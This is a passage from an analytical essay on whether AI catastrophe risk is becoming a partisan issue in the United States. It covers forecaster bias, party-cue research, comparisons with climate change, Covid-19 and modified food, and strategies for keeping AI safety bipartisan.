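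Conditional answers are also hard to score, because only one of the two conditions will ever be met. And they don't show who is right. If Republicans think the law would do nothing and Democrats think it would halve the risk, either belief could come from party loyalty or from experience with other regulators.

### Waiting for a new president

The economists' forecasts suggest a way to test for partisan bias, by checking whether the gap between the parties changes when the presidency changes hands. Suppose that Democratic forecasters give a p(doom) of 12% and Republican ones 6% under a Republican president, and that the figures become 8% and 10% under a Democrat. The Democratic figure has gone from six points above the Republican one to two points below it. That eight-point swing cannot come from a lasting difference between the two groups, such as Democrats knowing more about AI, because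 such a difference would be there under both presidents.

The gap can be suspicious even if it doesn't reverse. Among the economists Kay and colleagues studied, it appeared under Republican presidents and nearly vanished under Democratic ones, so a researcher who looked only for a reversal would have missed this pattern.

In Pew's surveys, Republicans were more uneasy about AI than Democrats before Trump returned to office, and less uneasy afterwards. But this is only one change of president, and the gap had begun to shrink before it. The next scheduled chance for a test is January 2029, and only if a Democrat wins the election. Researchers would need to start collecting forecasts well before then.

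Conditional questions would help to distinguish bias from sincere expectations about how each party would govern. If the two groups' estimates moved apart even when the question specified the same laws and enforcement, expected policy would be a much less convincing explanation. The test still can't detect errors that both parties share, or any bias that stays the same whoever governs, including most bias from loyalty to camps within the AI field.

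### Scoring forecasts that come due soon

Forecasters can be scored on questions that resolve within a year or two, such as whether an AI system will pass a certain test. Scoring gives them a reason to be accurate, and over time the scores would show whether either party's forecasters were consistently too high or too low. Tetlock and Mellers (2011), in *Intelligent Management of Intelligence Agencies*, recommend that both parties agree on the scoring method in advance, so that neither can later claim the results were political. They were writing about American intelligence agencies, which politicians blame for both false alarms and missed threats, and forecasters of AI catastrophe could expect the same treatment.

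A forecaster's score over a year depends partly on luck. Aldous (2019), in *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, simulated tournaments of 100 questions. A forecaster whose probabilities were typically off by ten percentage points beat one typically off by 15 about 78% of the time. But when 300 people competed, with typical errors ranging from zero to 30 points, the winner was most likely to be around the hundredth most accurate. The best forecasters gave nearly the same answers and so got nearly the same score, and one of the many less accurate forecasters was likely to beat them by luck.

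In another of Aldous's simulations, half the contestants always forecast too high and half too low, as two parties might. Whenever unusually many or unusually few of the events happened, some of the biased contestants beat the more accurate ones. So if a bad year for AI accidents put the more worried party's forecasters at the top of the rankings, that would be weak evidence that they were right to be worried. Aldous assumed that forecasters make independent errors, which he calls unrealistic, so the exact rankings matter less than the general warning.

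People whose forecasts fail also make excuses. *Forecasting tournaments* (2014) lists two common ones: the event almost happened, or it will happen eventually. Someone who predicted a disaster by 2028 can say in 2029 that it is only late, and on a subject like AI they may be right.

Scoring in the persuasion tournament did not show which long-range estimates to trust, either. *Improving judgments of existential risk*, a plan for tournaments on these risks, says debates about the distant future tend to stall because "we lack reliable ways to weigh clashing claims". It proposes to keep scoring short-term forecasts strictly while trying new methods for long-term ones.

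Accuracy scores could at least discourage people from dismissing a forecaster because of her politics. *Predicting progress*, a preprint, followed 520 people for three years as they forecast trends such as armed conflict and carbon dioxide levels. Their political ideology did little to predict their accuracy. Intellectual humility, a willingness to recognise the limits of one's own knowledge, predicted it better.

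### Panels with both parties on them

A panel with equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans would reduce the effect of correlated error. Suppose errors have a correlation of 0.3 within each party and none between parties. Fifty Democrats and fifty Republicans would then be worth about six independent forecasters, compared with about three if all 100 came from one party. If the parties tended to err in opposite directions, with a correlation of −0.3 between them, the same 100 people would be worth about 143. Davis-Stober and colleagues conclude more generally that the best person to add to a group is the one most different from the rest, and that it can be worth adding a less skilled forecaster if her errors are different enough.

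The evidence that mixed groups do better in practice is encouraging but indirect. *The Wisdom of Polarized Crowds* (Shi, Teplitskiy and colleagues, 2017) studied more than 230,000 Wikipedia articles and inferred editors' politics from whether they worked mainly on liberal or conservative topics. More politically diverse teams produced higher-quality articles, even in science. Their talk pages had longer debates but fewer hostile outbursts.

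The reported effect looks larger than it is. An increase of one unit in a team's political spread multiplied the odds of a higher quality grade by about 19 for political articles and a little under two for scientific ones. But one unit is the full range of the measure, from a team whose members all agree to one split evenly between the two extremes. An increase of 0.04, the spread among all editors of political articles, would raise the odds by about 12% for politics and 2% or 3% for science. Editors also chose their own teams, and a computer program graded the articles on features of their content, so better grades do not necessarily mean fewer factual mistakes.

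Exchanging views only within their own party may not make people more extreme or less accurate, despite the common expectation that it will. *The wisdom of partisan crowds* (Becker, Porter and Centola, 2019) found that social influence in one-party groups made factual beliefs more accurate and less polarised. Becker cautions that the participants had a reason to be accurate, and that a group trying to stir up controversy might behave differently, as George Washington University's *Echo Chambers May Not Be as Dangerous as You Think* reports.

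Exposure to different opinions does not reliably improve forecasts either. In an undergraduate thesis, *Exposure to Similar vs. Diverse Perspectives in Forecasting Tournaments*, Chen (2023) analysed an experiment in which 518 people made forecasts and then saw either similar or varied forecasts and reasons from supposed teammates. Seeing varied views made no significant difference to accuracy, and people who saw them rated conservatives less warmly than people who saw similar views. This was a weaker test than a real discussion between Democrats and Republicans, because the views varied in content rather than by party and people only read them.

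For AI catastrophe, the main obstacle is finding 50 Republicans who know the subject, because few conservatives work on AI safety. A panel balanced by party could also come entirely from one side of the debate over AI risk.

### Asking for a number, and what it does to people

Organisers can also change the question they ask. *Rational inference strategies and the genesis of polarization and extremism* cites an experiment in which people who had to choose between two options gathered lopsided evidence, while people who had to estimate how strongly the evidence favoured one option gathered a fairer sample. This suggests asking people how likely catastrophe is, from 0 to 100, rather than whether they believe in it. *Do you really believe that?* found clusters of extreme partisans in people's stated attitudes to global warming and to race and crime, but not in the estimates they gave when paid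 for accuracy. But people can also give a number to show loyalty once they know which numbers their side gives.

In a 2019 paper in the journal Cognition, Barbara Mellers, Philip Tetlock and Hal Arkes tested whether making forecasts changes people's politics. They recruited volunteers for a forecasting tournament and randomly assigned some to a control group that made no forecasts. The forecasters answered questions such as whether President Trump would announce America's withdrawal from the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement, within his first 100 days. *Why good forecasters become better people* (Harford, 2018) reports that by the end the forecasters held more moderate views on a range of policies than the control group, and also thought their opponents less extreme.

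The abstract reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Forecasting tournaments, epistemic humility and attitude depolarization* (2018) explains why forecasting tournaments might reduce polarisation. Participants must turn a claim like "Trump will trigger a ruinous trade war" into a probability and track their accuracy, which is hard to do without considering how the other side could be right.

The forecasting company Good Judgment describes the moderate forecasters as participants who "actively engaged" in a two-year tournament, which makes the result less certain. If the researchers compared only active forecasters with the control group, they lost some of the benefit of random assignment, because people who keep answering questions for months may have been more open-minded from the start.

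More moderate opinions are not necessarily more accurate. If one party put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 2% and the other at 30%, and a tournament brought both to 10%, the second party would have become less accurate if 30% had been right. It is also unclear whether a tournament would moderate estimates of p(doom). The volunteers answered questions about current politics and could soon see how they had done. Participants in the persuasion tournament also spent months forecasting but hardly changed their estimates of the chance of extinction.

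## Can the lack of party alignment last?

While neither party has a fixed view of the danger from AI, party loyalty can distort estimates of catastrophe only to a limited extent. How long this lasts depends partly on whether voters take their opinions from party leaders or the reverse. A president could divide the public within weeks if voters follow leaders, but if leaders follow voters, Republican voters' unease about AI should restrain Republican politicians.

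### Who follows whom

John Zaller's *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992) is the best-known account of how leaders influence voters. Zaller argued that most people have no ready-made opinion on most issues. They hear messages from politicians and journalists, accept those that don't clash with their values, and answer pollsters with whatever comes to mind. People who follow politics closely hear more of these messages and are quicker to notice which side a message comes from. So the most attentive voters should be the most likely to agree with party leaders when both parties' leaders agree, and the most divided when those leaders disagree.

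Pew's series on concern about AI roughly fits this. The level of concern changed among liberal Democrats and conservative Republicans, who tend to follow politics more closely than moderates. But their views might have changed because of their own values rather than any leader's influence.

Donald Trump had taken both liberal and conservative positions on the same issues, which gave political scientists an unusual chance to separate party from values. In *Does Party Trump Ideology?* (2019), Barber and Pope told some people that Trump held a liberal position, told others that he held a conservative one, and told the rest nothing about his position. BYU News' *Does political party trump ideology?* gives the sample as 1,300 Americans and quotes a question that first tells people Trump supports a minimum wage above $10 an hour. Many people moved towards whichever position they were told he held.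 Strong Republicans and self-described conservatives were among the most likely to do so, even when the position was liberal. *Does issue importance attenuate partisan cue-taking?* reports that Democrats also responded to Barack Obama's positions, though less strongly.

People who knew little about politics were also among the most likely to follow Trump. This seems to contradict Zaller, but the researchers made sure that everyone in the two groups heard Trump's position. Outside an experiment, the least informed voters often never hear it, so party leaders may have the most trouble reaching the people who are most willing to follow them.

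Opinions that people give in an experiment may not last after it ends. Slothuus and Bisgaard (2021), in *How Political Parties Shape Public Opinion in the Real World*, interviewed the same Danish voters five times in 2010 and 2011, while parties changed position on two popular welfare schemes. The centre-right government cut the maximum period of unemployment benefit from four years to two, and the prime minister later proposed abolishing early retirement. Aarhus BSS's *When parties change their position, voters follow* reports that, among voters for the parties that changed position, average support on a scale from 0 to 1 rose from 0.57 to 0.71 for the benefit cut and from 0.69 to 0.87 for ending early retirement. Voters for other parties kept their opinions.

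The researchers interviewed the same people each time, so voters switching parties can't explain the change. The average voter already slightly favoured the cuts, if 0.5 counts as neutral, but Slothuus and Bisgaard's claim that parties turned opponents into supporters may be true of many voters. A shift of about 15 points is still large. If Republican concern about AI fell by that much, the gap in Pew's series would grow from seven points to 22. This comparison is rough because the Danish figures are averages on a scale and Pew's are shares of people.

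Party cues can influence people even when they have a personal stake in the outcome. Slothuus and Bisgaard found this in *Party over Pocketbook?* (2021), a study of a dispute over the pay and working rights of Danish public employees.

Cues work better on some subjects than on others. In *Mapping the Boundaries of Elite Cues*, Guisinger and Saunders (2016) compared several international issues. On some, any expert could change people's opinions, even one from the other party, while on others only messages from a party made a difference. In three other survey experiments, people followed their party less after learning that lobbyists and donors had influenced its position. This could weaken cues on AI, because both parties take the industry's money.

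Politicians also follow voters. ITIF's *Polling as Propaganda* (2026) criticises a survey by Blue Rose Research whose last slide showed which messages about AI would most increase support for Democrats. A party that chooses its messages this way lets voters decide at least what it emphasises.

Some Republican voters want more regulation than Trump does. In an AI Policy Institute poll taken weeks after Trump's June 2026 order on voluntary reviews, 64% of Republicans and 76% of Democrats supported a formal government review of the most advanced models before release (Miami Herald, *How do Democrats, Republicans feel about AI?*). Toscano and Stone's survey of voters supports the same conclusion. But neither result shows that Republicans would resist a clear instruction from Trump. His order may even have made reviews more acceptable to them.

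### Experiments on AI itself

Few experiments have attached party labels to AI, and none seems to have tested what happens when a party leader takes a position on AI catastrophe. Mitts and Raviv (2024) come fairly close in *How Media Coverage and Elite Communication Shape Public Opinion on AI Regulation*. They randomly varied the content and source of a message about AI and measured support for regulation. Their messages covered racial bias, automation at work and the social effects of large language models. The parties already disagree about racial bias, so a cue that changed opinions on that subject might not change them on extinction.

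*Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (2024) describes an experiment designed to test whether people excuse their own party for using AI to deceive voters. Some Americans were told about Democratic candidates doing this, and others about Republican candidates. Participants were also asked whether the development of powerful AI should stop immediately for the time being. In a group of 1,477 people who on average rated Republicans far more warmly than Democrats, 41% said yes. Because the experiment linked the parties to misusing AI rather than to restricting it, it can't show how those people would react if Trump called a ban a Democratic plot.

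For *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (2026), Battiston, Boffa and colleagues surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. They showed most of them a statement about the economic effects of AI and automation by an imaginary politician with no party label. A pessimistic statement raised the share who wanted politicians to intervene by 6.7 percentage points, and an optimistic one lowered it by 2.6.

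The messages also brought opinions closer together, because people reacted more to the optimistic or pessimistic statement that went against their earlier view of the technology. Optimistic and balanced statements made people about three points less willing to sign a petition. Battiston and colleagues think these results help explain why parties had mostly left AI alone, since parties look for issues that divide voters and get their own supporters to act.

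Adding a party label might reverse this. A 2018 experiment asked people what effects they expected from automatic voter registration, which both Democratic-run and Republican-run states had adopted. When Democratic leaders endorsed it, Republicans expected it to make elections less fair. A p(doom) is also an expectation, so if the same thing happened with AI, a Democratic leader who warned of extinction could lower Republicans' p(doom).

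*Artificial Intelligence and Political Polarization*, an experiment scheduled for August to November 2026, tests a related idea. Participants think about one of their identities, such as their economic one, and then divide $100 among organisations that deal with different consequences of AI. The experiment's policy questions cover inequality, retraining, national security and discrimination, so they also leave out catastrophe.

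### Whether the change of president explains the shift

Between 2023 and 2026, the gap between the parties in Pew's series moved 20 points, and Democrats became the more concerned party. Four of those points came before the 2024 election, ten between the 2024 and 2025 surveys, and six afterwards. The first four could easily be chance, since the margin of error on a change in the gap is about five points if the samples are similar in size. The ten-point move is too big for that, and it came in the interval that includes Trump's return to office.

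Democrats' concern stayed at 46% until 2024 and then rose, which is consistent with a reaction against the new president. Republicans' concern had already fallen by four points in 2024, when Trump himself called AI dangerous, so his words do not explain that drop well.

Schneier on Security's *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge* (2026) argues that Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws clarified where each side stood. The order may have hardened the division, but it can't have started it, because Pew Research Center had found the parties level six months earlier. The Washington Times links the parties' diverging opinions of AI companies to the new administration's enthusiasm for AI, but much else changed between 2024 and 2026.

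Other explanations also fit the dates:

- People may worry less about many things when their own party governs, whatever the president says about AI.
- Democrats may have turned against AI because technology executives became close to Trump.
- Democrats are more likely than Republicans to have degrees and office jobs, and chatbots improved quickly at office work.

News coverage fits the pattern less well. Defense One (2023) reported on a study that found left-leaning outlets were more averse to AI than right-leaning ones, yet Republican voters were more worried than Democrats at the time. If those outlets made Democrats more worried, the effect took about two years to appear.

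Later surveys could test the explanation about jobs. If it is right, office workers in both parties should be more worried than manual workers, and the gap between the parties should shrink when researchers compare people in the same occupation.

### Climate change, Covid-19 and modified food

Climate change took decades to become a party issue. In 1988 George H. W. Bush, a Republican, campaigned for president on a promise to fight the greenhouse effect. McCright and Dunlap (2011), in *The Politicization of Climate Change*, used Gallup polls to track how many people thought the effects of global warming had already begun. In 2001 about 60% of Democrats and 50% of Republicans thought so. By 2010 the shares were about 70% and 30%.

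In *Party Cues in the News* (2021), Merkley and Stecula found that Democratic politicians appeared in climate news more often than Republicans did and with a clearer message, and that Republican voters tended to become more sceptical afterwards. They put more weight on this than on the common explanation for the partisan divide over climate change, that fossil-fuel companies and Republican politicians spread doubt. On this account, many Republicans formed their position in reaction to the Democrats'. The order of events can't prove this, because industry campaigns may have been responding to the same debates. But it suggests that a party can divide the public on an issue by championing it, even if the other party's leaders say little.

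Covid-19 divided the parties within weeks. On 28 February 2020 Trump called Democrats' criticism of his response "their new hoax". In mid-March, Pew found that 59% of Democrats and 33% of Republicans considered the virus a major threat to the health of the American population. By July the figures were 85% and 46%.

Genetically modified food, by contrast, caused years of public argument but hardly divided the parties. In 2016 Pew found that 40% of Democrats and 39% of Republicans thought it was worse for health than other food. Food and seed companies spent about $45 million to defeat a labelling proposal in California in 2012. There was also a fight over preemption, in which Congress passed a national labelling law in 2016, with sponsors and votes from both parties, that overrode a stricter one in Vermont.

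The table compares these issues with AI on four features that might explain why some divided the parties.

| Feature | Climate change | Covid-19 | Modified food | AI | Does it push AI towards sorting? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the remedy | High and lasting | High and immediate | Low (labels) | Low for audits, very high for a pause | Weakly for audits, strongly for a pause |
| Industry money | Large, mostly for Republicans | Scattered | Large, for candidates of both parties | Large, to both parties, with the biggest donors leaning Republican | Moderately |
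| Visible harm | Slow and easy to dispute | Immediate, but uneven between places | None established | Break-ins and job fears, no catastrophe | Unclear |
| Who spoke first | Scientists, then mainly Democrats | The president and state governors | Campaign groups and companies | Researchers and executives, then the White House | Weakly at first, more strongly since 2025 |

Three past issues are too few to show which feature matters most, but they do show that industry money doesn't always divide the parties (it didn't over modified food) and that visible deaths don't always unite them (they didn't over Covid-19). The two issues that divided the parties both had expensive remedies and party leaders who disagreed in public, while modified food had neither.

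By this comparison, AI is like genetically modified food when campaigners ask for incident reports and audits, and like climate change when they ask for a halt. Jacobson and colleagues similarly found that the choice of policy tool could break up an agreement in state legislatures. AI is becoming more like climate change in the positions party leaders take. Trump has publicly opposed a slowdown, and the Democrats who want one are becoming more vocal, though their party has not adopted the demand.

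A serious accident could unite the parties or divide them. The break-in at Hugging Face led within days to bills with sponsors from both parties. But if a disaster killed people, voters would ask whether the president should have prevented it, and his supporters and opponents would probably disagree.

### Other countries

Parties outside the United States also differ a lot over AI, at least among politicians. They should differ less if the American party system caused the sorting. For *Meeting the Coming Wave*, Chueri and Törnberg (2026) searched 1.5 million speeches given in 33 national parliaments between January 2023 and April 2026 and found 5,317 about AI and work. They used a language model to classify the speeches and checked its classifications against those of human coders.

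Among speeches that took a clear view, about nine in ten from the radical left described AI as a threat to workers. Liberal, conservative, Christian democratic and radical-right parties described it as an opportunity in 80–86% of theirs, and as a threat in about a third (a speech could do both). Social democrats mentioned threat and opportunity about equally often, and greens mentioned threat more often.

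The radical right's enthusiasm is surprising, because workers whose jobs are exposed to automation are more likely to vote for radical-right parties. Chueri and Törnberg suggest that these parties' politicians find it easier to talk about national strength and the danger of falling behind than about rights at work. If so, Josh Hawley is unusual among populist-right politicians in attacking AI for harming working people.

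Parties in government were also keener on AI than parties in opposition, after adjusting for party family, country and year. Chueri and Törnberg do not claim that taking office makes a party keener on AI. But governments have to answer for growth and national strategy, which would give Republicans a reason to become more enthusiastic after January 2025 even without Trump's influence.

These speeches are only indirect evidence of how parties view catastrophic AI risk. They concern jobs, and even in 2026 AI and work took up well under 1% of parliamentary debate. Politicians may also be more divided than their voters, as the weak divisions Flanders and Nungsari found among voters in 24 countries suggest.

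Denmark's experience of Covid-19 shows how much party leaders can matter outside America. Danish parties across the spectrum supported restrictions, and Rune Slothuus told Aarhus BSS that their agreement helped prevent the kind of division seen in the United States. If so, having several parties does not in itself protect a country from such division, and Danish voters would probably divide over AI too if their parties did.

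### What people predicted

Early in the debate, EA Forum commenter Odd anon expected the right to become "the more pro-safety side, unless something changes a lot". Polls at the time supported this. In an Ipsos poll, 70% of Trump voters and 60% of Biden voters agreed that AI might put humanity's future at risk. In a Monmouth poll, 31% of Republicans and 21% of Democrats were very worried that AI could threaten the existence of the human race.

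Circumstances did change a lot when Republicans won the White House and investors who oppose strict regulation gave heavily to their campaigns. By 2026 Democrats were more worried about AI in daily life and much more likely to want regulation. The prediction looks wrong on both counts, though a number of prominent Republicans still fit it, and its exception for big changes makes it hard to score.

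In 2025 other forum writers predicted that the issue would quickly become politicised, with the sides reversed. One argued that office workers and students, who are mostly on the left, would turn against AI as it threatened their careers, while business owners and manual workers on the right would welcome it. The writer compared AI safety to pandemic safety just before Covid-19 and expected mass protest and possibly civil war.

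The writer correctly predicted that Democrats would become the more worried party, but the divide has so far been smaller than predicted. About half of Republicans are still more concerned than excited about AI, and the parties have not split over extinction risk as they did over Covid-19. The writer's explanation, that Democrats fear for their jobs, is also unproven, because dislike of Trump and his allies would have moved them the same way. Dolan more cautiously predicts that existing party disputes will absorb AI, because politicians find it easy to exploit voters' fears and hopes about the economy.

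### Keeping both parties involved

To keep AI risk from becoming a partisan issue like climate change, safety advocates most often propose recruiting messengers from both parties. Research on party cues supports this, since people listen to their own leaders and may turn against a proposal because the other side's leaders like it. A Republican who warns about AI should therefore persuade more Republicans than a Democrat who uses the same words. But a messenger can lose standing by disagreeing with the party's leader, and Slothuus and Bisgaard's results suggest that many voters would side with the leader.

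Others recommend narrow demands, such as standard safety tests and a confidential database where companies report incidents, like the one for aviation. These measures cost little, so industry has less reason to fight them, and they would give both parties the same facts to argue from. But some advocates think audits are far from enough. If preventing a catastrophe requires a halt to AI development, a demand that both parties can accept may be too weak to help.

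A third proposal is for safety advocates to stay silent on other causes. One writer imagines an astronomer who warns that an asteroid may hit Earth in 2035 and then posts constantly about zoning. People would start to doubt that she believed in the asteroid, and anyone who disliked her views on housing would have another reason to ignore her. Some advocates also favour keeping a polite distance from AI ethics, because its concern with bias sounds left-wing to many Republicans.

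Silence is probably the easiest of these proposals to carry out, but there is little evidence that it works. Climate campaigners talked about protecting everyone's children, and the parties still divided over climate change. If the main reason was the cost of the remedies, more discipline on social media would not have prevented this.

Some advocates reject neutrality between the parties. They argue that both parties can agree with a neutral idea and then ignore it, whereas an issue that one party adopts gets money, activists and a place in its programme. Environmentalists and abortion campaigners have kept working for decades with support mainly from one side. Some advocates would go further and join the left now, since many people there already distrust AI companies. Their critics answer that many on the left think AI is a scam that doesn't work, which makes them poor allies for people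 who worry that AI might become dangerously capable.

For federal law, the cross-party approach currently has the better case. Democrats can't override Trump's veto, and a policy that one party adopts alone may not survive the next election. Trump revoked Biden's main order on AI on his first day back in office. In states that Democrats control, however, they can pass strict laws without Republican help, and waiting for it could delay those laws by years. Each such law would protect people sooner, but it would also give Republicans elsewhere another reason to see AI safety as a Democratic cause.
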